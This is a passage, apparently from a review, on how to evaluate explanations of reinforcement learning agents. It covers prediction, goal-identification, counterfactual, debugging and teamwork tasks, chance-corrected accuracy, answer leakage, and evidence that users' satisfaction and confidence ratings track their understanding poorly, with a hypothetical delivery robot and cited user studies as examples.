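Comparing an explanation with no explanation can show that it helps, but not whether a simpler aid would help as much with less work. In the invented experiment from the first section, people predicted 6.5 turns out of ten correctly from video alone and 7.5 when they also had the reward bars. If a third group had seen the video with a line of text saying "lobby crowded" and also scored 7.5, there would be little reason to split the reward into types, train a separate value for each and teach porters to read a chart.

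Gyevnar and Towers note that a person and an agent can often complete a shared task without any explanation, so a high team score does not by itself show that the explanation helped. The appropriate control condition depends on the claim researchers are testing.

Few papers make such comparisons. Saulières's 55 papers are only 23 per cent of his total, and each compared its method with another XRL method, which may be just as elaborate. Debugging is a core application of XRL, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that limited work has compared how well different methods support it. A developer therefore has little basis for choosing between reward bars and a saliency map other than their popularity. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods,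 and 47 per cent gave popularity as a reason for their choice, while only 29 per cent cited rigorous research.

A paper that lacks this comparison can still report a real benefit. If porters with the bars made better decisions than porters without them, the authors should report that, but they shouldn't claim that porters need the bars or that the benefit comes specifically from decomposing the reward.

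### When a paper may stop at faithfulness

Saulières thinks every XRL method should have at least a user study. Many researchers would reply that this is too much to require of a new method. User studies cost money, take time, and usually need approval from an ethics board. A method may also fail for purely technical reasons, and showing participants bars that don't add up to the robot's values would waste their time. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise consider evaluation without people reasonable when a method is not yet mature, when experiments on people would be unethical, or when earlier experiments have already validated the type of explanation. They also hold that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution.

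Evaluations without participants can still be useful. Atrey and colleagues used no participants and produced some of the most useful evidence about saliency maps. For many papers, testing faithfulness alone would be an improvement. Only 56 per cent of explainability papers claim to test it, and nearly a quarter of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues either had not evaluated it or had assumed it.

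Immaturity can justify postponing a user study, but it can't excuse a whole literature indefinitely. Even new methods can be tested with users. According to Bekkemoen's list, the paper in which Amir and Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS included a user study. In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that methods can come first and foundations later, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning always had a clear signal of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate. Explainability has no such signal. A researcher can produce another way to colour in a Breakout screen without anyone being able to tell whether it is better than earlier ones.

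A paper may legitimately test only faithfulness, provided it claims nothing more. For a surrogate of the robot's policy, the developers could write: "In 97 per cent of 10,000 states recorded on ordinary weekdays, the tree chose the same turn as the robot." The sentence should include those conditions because, as Milani and colleagues point out, a surrogate learns only from the states it was shown and may not hold up in new ones, so the result doesn't cover a fire drill. The developers could add that the tree has twelve rules and that they designed it for porters but haven't tested it with any. Bekkemoen urges researchers to name the intended user and the question the explanation should answer, which they can do without claiming that the explanation succeeds.

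The developers could not write that the tree "helps porters" or is "intuitive". Calling it "interpretable" would also be a claim about people if they used the word as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, to mean the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They could support that claim with an earlier user study if it tested trees of about the same size on readers much like the porters. Otherwise, the accurate description is "a decision tree with twelve rules".

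## Which tasks show that someone understands a policy?

A porter who says she understands the delivery robot may be mistaken, so researchers have to test her with a task she would probably fail if she didn't understand it. Gyevnar and Towers collected such tasks for reinforcement learning as ways to measure actionability, and they argue that researchers should choose which behaviour to measure based on the explanation's goal and audience.

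They distinguish debugging, in which developers check an agent before release or investigate a fault afterwards, from teaming, in which people work with an agent while it is in use. The table applies their tasks to the delivery robot and adds two that other researchers have used, choosing between agents and diagnosing a failure.

| Task | Question about the robot | A decision it resembles |
|---|---|---|
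| Next action | Which way will it turn at this fork? | A visitor picks a side of the corridor to pass on |
| Goal | Is it trying to deliver quickly, avoid people or save its battery? | A developer decides whether the reward produced the right behaviour |
| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift or the charging point? | The head porter decides whether to wait or reroute it |
| Change of state | What would make it turn right instead? | The accountant decides whether to move a trolley |
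| Choice of agent | Which of two robots will deliver more parcels? | The building's owner decides which one to buy |
| Failure diagnosis | Why did it stop outside the lift? | A developer decides what to repair |
| Team score | How many parcels do porter and robot deliver together? | The porter decides when to step in |
| Conflict | How often do they get in each other's way? | The porter decides which jobs to leave to the robot |

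### Predicting the next action

The participant sees a state and picks the agent's next action from a list. The score is the share of correct answers. Researchers get the answer key by running the policy, so the task works in almost any environment. If the agent has too many possible actions to list, such as every angle of a steering wheel, researchers offer a selection. They can also ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent rates lowest.

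In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict the next action of an agent that played StarCraft II. Participants first watched five clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new ten-second clips. After each one, they chose between three descriptions of the agent's next action or answered "I don't know". A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

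Under these rules, someone who always answers "I don't know" gets 8 points out of 16, while someone who guesses at random between the three actions averages 5.3. The group without explanations averaged 8.53, which could have come mostly from "I don't know" answers. Madumal and colleagues therefore rescored the answers, giving no points for "I don't know". The group's average fell only to 8.47, so its members had hardly used that option and had predicted slightly more than half of the actions correctly.

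Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of classifiers and required participants to make a prediction for every item. If participants can skip items, an explanation that covers only a few special cases may look better than it is.

### How much can guessing earn?

The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, so a participant who guesses its action at random will be right 25 per cent of the time. But if the robot moves forward in 60 per cent of the sampled states, a participant who always answers "forward" will score 60 per cent. Anyone who has watched the robot for a few minutes could find this strategy without knowing why the robot turns.

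Chance-corrected accuracy takes this into account:

$$\text{corrected accuracy}=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here a is the participants' accuracy and c is the accuracy of the guessing strategy. A result of 0 means they did no better than guessing, 1 means they were always right, and a negative number means they did worse than guessing.

If people score 68 per cent with the explanation and 64 per cent without it, the gain is 4 points. With c at 0.60, the corrected scores are (0.68 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.20 and (0.64 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.10. With c wrongly set at 0.25, they would be 0.57 and 0.52, and both groups would seem to understand the robot fairly well. Comparing 68 per cent with a chance level of 25 per cent would attribute a gain of 43 points to the explanation instead of 4. Reporting only that the explanation doubled the corrected score would also be misleading, since the gain is one more correct answer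 in 25.

The correction removes only the score people could get by guessing, so it doesn't replace a control group. Researchers can also lower c back to 25 per cent by sampling equally many states for each action, but turns will then be far more common in the test than in the robot's ordinary operation.

Participants who score below chance on a prediction task are probably following a wrong theory of the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, participants predicted which quarter of a map an agent would attack, so a random guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, every group scored 25 per cent or less.

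### Identifying the goal and the sub-goal

To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers write several reward functions and train an agent on each. The participant watches one agent and picks its goal from a list. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this with a small grid world in which a soldier might be trying to protect a villager, just kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible. Strange goals are useful because participants can't rely on picking the most sensible one. Towers and colleagues used this task to compare explanation methods.

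Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one, for example, mainly learned to avoid ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five states and the action it took in each, then chose from a list of six objects up to two that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pac-Man himself didn't affect the score, since every agent's strategy depended on his position. Someone who picked one of the other five objects at random for each agent would average 0.6 points out of 3. The group without explanations averaged 0.8, so it had learned very little about the agents' strategies.

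In *From Actions to Words*, participants received a summary of an agent and had to find that agent among three videos. Their scores depend heavily on the other two videos, because a goal-directed agent is easy to tell from one that moves at random.

A weakness of goal identification is that the answer key records what the researchers rewarded, which may differ from what the agent learned. If the soldier has learned to guard a bridge that the villager lives beside, a participant who notices this will lose a point.

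Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, raise a similar problem. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand, and a participant who disagrees with a label could be right. But a developer debugging a long task often wants to know what the agent is doing over the next few steps, and an explanation can mention the next action or the final goal without revealing the sub-goal.

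### Changing the state to change the action

In one task, participants see a state and the agent's action, and have to find a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. They can choose from a list of changes or edit the state themselves. The researchers then run the policy on the altered state to see whether the action changes. If participants have to find the smallest change that works, scoring takes a lot of work, because the researchers have to rule out every smaller change.

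Hase and Bansal used a version that is easier to score. They showed people an input and the classifier's output, then changed the input and asked them to predict the new output. This tests whether people can predict the effect of a change, but not whether they can think of a useful one.

A participant can also make a successful edit without understanding the policy. For example, blocking the left corridor with a filing cabinet will make the robot turn right, even if the participant knows nothing about its collision penalty. Researchers can prevent this by allowing only edits that leave both routes open, such as changing the number of people in the lobby.

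### Choosing the better agent

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Participants watched summary videos of two agents at a time and chose the one they thought was more skilful. An answer was correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score, so a guess had a 50% chance of being correct.

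Many people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the two agents chose the wrong one. Their comments suggest that they were misled by a single clip of the best agent's frog hopping back and forth between logs. The clip was genuine but not typical of the agent's skill. One participant found the agent "very indecisive" and preferred a weaker one that seemed to have a plan.

When a task asks participants to choose the better agent, the correct answer can also be uncertain. Amitai and Amir calculated each agent's average score from ten games, which is weak evidence that an agent with 55,000 points is better than one with 50,000. They also point out that which agent is better often depends on what the user wants. For example, one buyer of a self-driving car may want speed while another wants caution. Researchers therefore have to tell participants what the agent is for.

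Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two Pac-Man agents should play on their behalf to score more points, and which to survive longer. They cropped the score and the remaining lives out of the pictures, and dropped one comparison because the two agents survived almost equally long. Participants who had been better at identifying the agents' strategies did not make better choices. Huber and colleagues explain that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will earn more, but an aggressive agent can collect very high rewards for eating blue ghosts. A wrong choice can therefore come from misunderstanding Pac-Man rather than the policy.

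### Diagnosing a failure

Singh and colleagues showed participants a robot that failed to make coffee in a fictional kitchen because the researchers had moved, removed or obstructed something. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so a random guess had about a 6 per cent chance of being right. Lists make answers easy to score, but they also give participants a set of possible causes that a user whose robot fails at home would not have.

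The debugging task in *ASQ-IT* (2023) is closer to a developer's work. The researchers built a faulty driving agent from two policies. It drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane beside another car, and then switched to a policy that, for example, tried to hit other cars. Participants, who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, had to eliminate hypotheses about the fault, propose their own and verify them. Planting a fault lets researchers check whether participants' answers are correct, but real agents may have several faults at once, none with such a clear trigger.

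People may also name a fault without being able to fix it. *ACTER* (2024) asked users to correct failures as well as identify them. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note that Gyevnar and Towers measure debugging only through predictions, and propose measuring it by the repair instead. A developer, by default a language model, receives a broken agent and an explanation method and tries to fix the agent. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. In one planned fault, a data centre's temperature sensor reads five degrees too high.

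This measure gives credit for a partial repair and doesn't require anyone to describe the cause. But a skilled developer may find the fault by reading the code and ignore the explanation, so the plan includes a control without any explanation method. Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results yet.

### Time taken

Researchers can record how long participants take on any of these tasks. Gyevnar and Towers treat this time as an indirect sign of mental effort and warn that it is very noisy. Time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because participants may answer quickly when an explanation is clear or when they have given up.

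In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, some participants saw saliency maps, some saw reward bars, and some saw both. At every decision point, seeing both added more time than the sum of what each display added alone. Participants who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for all the other groups combined. This suggests that combining the displays was itself a burden.

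Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in time per failure, which averaged 3.55 minutes with explanations and 3.68 without. These times also included watching the video and typing a comment, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few seconds in reading the explanation. That difference would determine whether the explanation is useful to the visitor who has two seconds to step aside.

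### Working as a team

In a teamwork test, the participant receives explanations while doing a job with the agent. The usual score is what the team achieves, such as points in a game or parcels delivered. Gyevnar and Towers include cases in which a person oversees the agent, gets help from it, or works as its partner. As an example of such help, they cite an experiment by Puri and colleagues in which people solved chess puzzles with explanations from an agent.

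A team's score depends on the skill of both partners as well as on the explanation. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared people who received text, audio or no explanations from their agent partner. The 38 participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Such people may coordinate well with an agent without any explanation, or they may have more attention to spare for explanations than beginners would.

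Conflict between partners is a more specific measure. Researchers count how often the partners misinform each other, attempt the same job or block each other's way. For the delivery robot, they might count the times it and a porter set off for the same parcel. The count depends on how the researchers define a conflict, and it can mislead if they report it alone. A porter and a robot that always work on different floors will never block each other's way, but they may deliver fewer parcels than a pair that sometimes does.

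### When the explanation gives away the answer

If the screen shows reward bars for the test state, participants can predict the next action by picking the option with the highest total, even if they have no idea what the robot would do at another fork. Gyevnar and Towers point out that each task rules out certain explanations because they would give away the answer. A next-action test can't include explanations that state the next action, and a goal test can't include a full description of the goal. Counterfactual explanations often contain the change that a participant has to find.

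One remedy is to explain some states and test people on others. Hase and Bansal gave participants 16 examples to study, then removed the examples and tested participants on new inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* instead had participants predict the agent's action before they saw it and its explanation, so the explanation could help only with later predictions.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) keeps explanations that reveal the answer but measures their effect separately from that of the others. The method was developed for language models and counts an explanation as leaking if a model can predict the output from the explanation alone. It then averages the accuracy gains from leaking and non-leaking explanations, giving each group equal weight. If 90 per cent of explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the rest raise it by 2, the ordinary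 average is about 27 points and the adjusted one is 16.

An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. In the two datasets the paper examined, about 85 and 97 per cent of explanations written by people leaked it. The light that shows a visitor which way the robot will turn is useful because it gives away the answer, but predicting the turn from the light doesn't show that the visitor understands the policy.

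Some tests deliberately give participants material from which they can work out the answer. *ReShap* (2026) gave participants states from Atari games and a readable policy, and asked them to use the policy to work out the action. This fairly tests whether people can follow the policy's rules, but not whether they could predict the agent's actions without them. In Singh and colleagues' kitchen task, each snapshot came with a picture of the scene the agent had expected, so participants could look for the cause by comparing the two. Being able to find the cause this way is enough for a user who will have both pictures when the robot fails.

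### When the test repeats the training

If participants study the fork with a crowded lobby and are later tested on the same fork with the same crowd, they can answer from memory. Choosing a different video frame may not be enough, because consecutive frames of a game are often nearly identical. It is safer to take the test states from separate runs and check that they differ from the studied states in ways that can affect the policy's actions.

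Madumal and colleagues tested participants on eight clips of an agent's behaviour. In four, participants had already seen the chain of causes behind the behaviour, but with different numbers. In the other four, the behaviour was new, and participants had to combine chains from different training clips. They did slightly worse on the new behaviour. Scoring the two kinds of clip separately shows how well participants can apply an explanation beyond the cases used to teach it. A single total would not show this.

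### When all the states are easy

If a robot has walls on three sides, everyone can predict where it will go. A test of such states will show no benefit from any explanation, because people without one already predict almost perfectly. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly at 4 of the 14 decision points. At other points, almost everyone predicted incorrectly. The paper warns that pooling such different situations "cancels out" effects, so researchers should also report the results for each situation separately.

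States can also be easy to predict because the agent does what any sensible person would do, so participants can score well by asking what they would do themselves. Hase and Bansal addressed the equivalent problem in classifiers by balancing correct and incorrect classifications, so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true label. For the robot, researchers could include empty Sunday lobbies, which it avoids for no good reason. A pilot test without explanations would show which states people can already predict.

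### From one action to long-run behaviour

Predicting single actions can in principle reveal long-run behaviour, because someone who could predict the action in every state, and who knew how the building responds, could work out everything the robot will do. But a test covers only a few states, and people make mistakes. If a participant predicts each action with 90 per cent accuracy and her errors are independent, she has only a 35 per cent chance of predicting ten in a row. Many of those errors won't matter, such as mistaking which side of a pillar the robot will pass. She may also know that the robot will be late without being able to predict a single turn.

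People can also predict an agent's actions correctly without noticing a fault in it. The agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* greatly overestimated the damage it would do to its allies, but it never seemed to attack them when it had another option, so its choices gave little sign of the error. The researchers also asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions, and scored the descriptions against a list of ideas, with four basic ones worth 25 per cent each. Eight participants mentioned the overestimate, and all of them had seen reward bars.

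Other tests use direct questions about longer stretches of behaviour. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants chose the outcome they expected a few steps after a given state. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) asked which robots could complete a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task must always come before another. Seeing one typical run isn't enough to answer a question about what must always happen. Such questions also suit the head porter, who has to plan a whole day around the robot.

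Even accurate long-range predictions don't show that people will make better decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this outside reinforcement learning, with a simulated AI that judged whether meals were high in fat. Its explanations either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. People predicted its judgements correctly 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Another group judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they were right 63 per cent of the time if the explanation showed similar meals, but only 48 per cent if it listed ingredients.

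Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and accept the advice. A porter in a prediction test looks at the reward bars because the test is about the robot, but on her shift she is thinking about the parcels. Researchers can find out whether she uses the bars on shift only by recording which turns she overrides.

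## Do users' own ratings show that an explanation works?

The easiest way to evaluate the robot's reward bars is to ask the porters what they think of them. A questionnaire takes two minutes, needs no answer key and suits any kind of explanation. But ratings are self-reports of how porters feel about the bars. They are evidence that the bars work only if porters who feel they understand the robot usually do understand it.

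### What the questionnaires cover

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed two questionnaires for users. One, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A porter would rate whether she understands from the bars how the robot works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. She would also rate whether it shows her how to use the robot, is useful for her goals, shows how accurate the robot is and lets her judge when to trust it. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so a porter can agree strongly that the bars show her when not to trust the robot and still fail to stop either of its bad turns.

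Their trust scale also has eight statements, but these concern the system itself. For example, users rate how much they agree that its outputs are predictable, that they are wary of it and that it does better than a novice. Hoffman and colleagues designed the scale for people with considerable experience of a system. They recommend using it several times during a study, because trust changes as people see what the system does.

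There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale is valid. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers to judge how essential each statement was, which shows roughly what researchers mean by satisfaction. The scale's Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 shows that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, but not why they agreed.

In a test of whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few raters the p-value was just under 0.08. The 42.75 average also exceeds the published scale's maximum of 40, so the raters must have used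 a different version.

None of this shows that satisfied users perform better. Hoffman and colleagues list that as a hypothesis to test. They also cite research in which people overestimated their understanding of complex systems, and note that asking people to explain a system can correct this. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, described in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants likewise lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested on it. A porter who fills in the questionnaire before a prediction task may therefore rate the bars more highly than one who fills it in after.

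### Asking people which explanation they prefer

An early XRL study evaluated explanations only by users' preferences. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that simulates the consequences of the agent's policy and of an alternative that the user suggests. In the study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. They picked the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced their choice. They preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of single actions, and explanations with ample information to those with little.

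Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. They called the survey a pilot and planned to test later how much people learn from the explanations. Until someone runs that test, the preference for ample information is hard to interpret, because the participants never had to use it. More information can also burden users, as it did the people who saw saliency maps and reward bars together in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

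### Ratings and accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues collected users' ratings alongside a task with right answers. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned points for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. The third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point per time step, so it learned to die quickly.

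The 100 participants, from North America and the UK, had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour at one moment in the game. Each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Someone who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants rated their confidence after every answer. After the four questions on each method, they also rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well the explanation helped them understand the goal. The table shows these overall ratings, which run from 1 to 5.

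| Method | What participants saw | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past decisions | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | Text naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
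| Saliency map | A heat map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the video highest on every measure, so a developer choosing by ratings would have picked the most accurate method. But the ratings showed little of how much more accurate it was. The video scored 3.56 for understanding and the next-action text 3.50, although people were right 53 per cent of the time with the video and barely beat guessing with the text.

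Without the video, the next-action text would have had the highest ratings and the forecast rewards the lowest. Towers and colleagues suggest that people disliked the forecasts because these are the most technical of the four methods and require some idea of what a reward is. Yet people identified more goals with the forecasts than with the text. This six-point lead is weaker evidence than the gap between the video and the text, since a simple test that treats the 400 answers per method as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06.

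With the forecasts, too, participants did better than guessing mostly because of one goal. They identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5 per cent of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. Only the dying agent had negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign without understanding anything else on the chart. With the next-action text, participants similarly did best on one agent, identifying the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers about this text and "lose a life" in only 86. They may have relied on what they expected a player to want.

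### Confident and wrong

Towers and colleagues also compared accuracy at each level of confidence. The number of answers is in brackets.

| Confidence | Similar past decisions | Forecast rewards | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
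| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. "Very unconfident" answers were an exception at 80 per cent, but there were only five of them. Even with the video, two in five "very confident" answers were wrong.

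With the next-action text, participants' confidence seems to have been unrelated to their accuracy. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling when confidence rises, but it hardly changes from "unconfident" to "confident", and few answers were at either end of the scale. Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the text, but only 61 of those (about 28 per cent) were right.

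This absence of a relationship is partly unavoidable. If an explanation contains almost no information about the goal, everyone is guessing, and their confidence can't show which guesses are right. It is worrying, though, that people didn't notice they were guessing. If they had, most would have ticked "unconfident". With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 47 per cent of their answers, yet the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

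Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning. Their 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct. In an exploratory analysis, people's ratings correlated with the accuracy of their predictions only when the explanations were fully correct. Researchers who rely on ratings would therefore be least likely to notice a problem when the explanation is faulty. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so prediction scores can also miss misunderstandings.

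Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants in their survey found the instructions or the explanations confusing, that they asked only four questions per method, and that they included no attention checks after the opening questions. Participants who clicked without reading would have weakened any link between ratings and accuracy. However, the same people's confidence rose with their accuracy when they watched the videos, so carelessness alone can't explain the result.

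The evidence that the video method works is weaker than the evidence that users' ratings fail to show whether an explanation works. The study had no condition without an explanation, and the video was the only method that showed the agent playing. Anyone who sees Ms. Pac-Man eat a pill and chase the ghosts can make a good guess at her goal, even if the clip wasn't carefully chosen. Participants identified that goal 69.3 per cent of the time. Showing another group randomly chosen clips of the same agents would test whether the algorithm for finding similar moments adds anything. The two most accurate methods also come from Towers's own earlier work, which is another reason to repeat the comparison independently.

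### Rating text higher and predicting better with trees

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) varied the format of an explanation while keeping its content constant. Their agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its policy was a small decision tree. Each of the 231 participants saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree, a paragraph of text generated from a template, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program made of if-else statements.

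Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They then made the same predictions again with the explanation in front of them, and rated their confidence each time. Tambwekar and Gombolay combined the answers into a score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here *a* means after the explanation and *b* means before it. For each question *i*, δ is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 (not confident at all) to 1 (extremely confident). A participant who changed a wrong answer to a right one and was very confident (0.8) both times gains 1.6 points on that question.

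This score combines accuracy with self-reported confidence. A participant who gave the right answer both times but went from slightly confident (0.4) to extremely confident gains 0.6 points without predicting any more accurately. The number of right answers is easier to interpret, and it was also higher with the tree. After adjustment for their first attempts, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the original text.

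The ratings were the opposite of the prediction results. People who saw the simplified text rated the agent as significantly more useful than people who saw the tree or the program did. Two of the three statements behind this rating were that using the "explainable agent" would improve the participant's effectiveness and performance, which makes the mismatch especially awkward. A plausible reason is that a paragraph is easy to read, but predicting what the car will do means following one chain of conditions to its end, and a tree lays those chains out separately.

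The conflict does not show that people prefer language to trees, since no participant compared two formats. Participants rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and their trust did not differ significantly between formats. In prediction, trees and programs also gave a smaller advantage over the simplified text to people with little experience of computer science than to those with more.

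### What else changes a rating

Before participants predicted the car's behaviour, Tambwekar and Gombolay showed half of them a video of the car reaching a finish line and the other half a video of it crashing. The same policy produced both videos. Those who saw the crash reported a worse attitude to the agent, for example about whether using it would be pleasant or wise, but they predicted its behaviour just as well. Similarly, if the delivery robot knocked over a vase on the morning of the survey, the porters might give the reward bars poor ratings even though they understood them.

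Part of the problem is how the questionnaires are worded. Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted theirs from one about online services, replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent", so participants rated the car and its explanation together. They decided against the trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues because it is meant for people with long experience of a system, and their participants had known the car for about 20 minutes.

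Trust ratings are hard to interpret even when people know the system well. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. More trust isn't necessarily better, since a porter who trusts the robot completely won't catch its wrong turns.

*The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, Pierson's master's thesis, also found that participants' reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with performance, and it recommends that researchers measure trust and effectiveness separately. The 232 participants saw video summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, explanations based on data about how the agents played, or both. They predicted moves, identified risks and important regions of the maze, and assessed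 the agents' overall abilities. The explanations based on data led to more correct answers than the videos. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) appear to have published the same study as a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL*.

Ratings of usefulness can depend on what people want to use the explanation for. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents. The results for perceived usefulness differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. A questionnaire with only the statement "this explanation is useful" would hide this difference. Using computed tests, they also found problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. A satisfaction questionnaire isn't designed to detect such problems.

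Studies with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, also give reason to doubt users' ratings. Shymanski and colleagues found that people were as satisfied with placebos as with informative explanations, even though the informative ones led to better test results. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports no significant difference in satisfaction.

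### Why researchers should still ask

The best argument for ratings is that an explanation can't help people who refuse to use it. One participant in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study ignored the text and relied on the video because they were "better with visual learning". Another, who had the program, called it "functionally useless". Tambwekar and Gombolay argue that developers have to balance how willing people are to adopt an explanation against how well it works.

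Suppose the reward bars would prevent six late parcels a week if every porter consulted them, but only a third of the porters do. The bars then prevent two, assuming the benefit is spread evenly. A plain warning that prevents three because everyone reads it would be the better choice, even though the bars would perform better in any experiment that required participants to study them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a system may be to see how easy it is to get prospective users to adopt it.

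A rating given after 20 minutes is a weak substitute for measuring adoption because, as Tambwekar and Gombolay point out, people may come to like a format they initially disliked. To measure adoption, researchers can install the panel and count how often porters open it in the fourth week. Adoption doesn't prove a benefit either. Hoffman and colleagues expect many users to be satisfied with shallow explanations and willing to adopt a system that has them.

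The case for ratings is stronger for effort and annoyance, which a task score doesn't measure. Two displays may lead to equally good decisions while one of them leaves the porters exhausted or irritated. Time taken gives some indication of effort, but a porter can work quickly and still find the display unpleasant to use. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the low ratings for forecast rewards show that people found the forecasts difficult, though not that the forecasts failed. The participants' comments also gave the researchers specific things to improve.

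Sometimes the outcome that matters is how users feel. If the developers add a light to the robot so that visitors feel less uneasy when they meet it in a corridor, the visitors' own reports are the right evidence. But to learn whether fewer visitors step into its path, someone has to watch the corridor.

### What a rating can support

If porters give the reward bars an average of 4.5 out of 5 for understanding, the developers can claim that porters felt they understood the bars. With a comparison group, they can also claim that porters found the bars clearer or less tiring than another display. These ratings don't show that porters understood the robot, made better decisions or trusted it to the right degree. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how porters feel.

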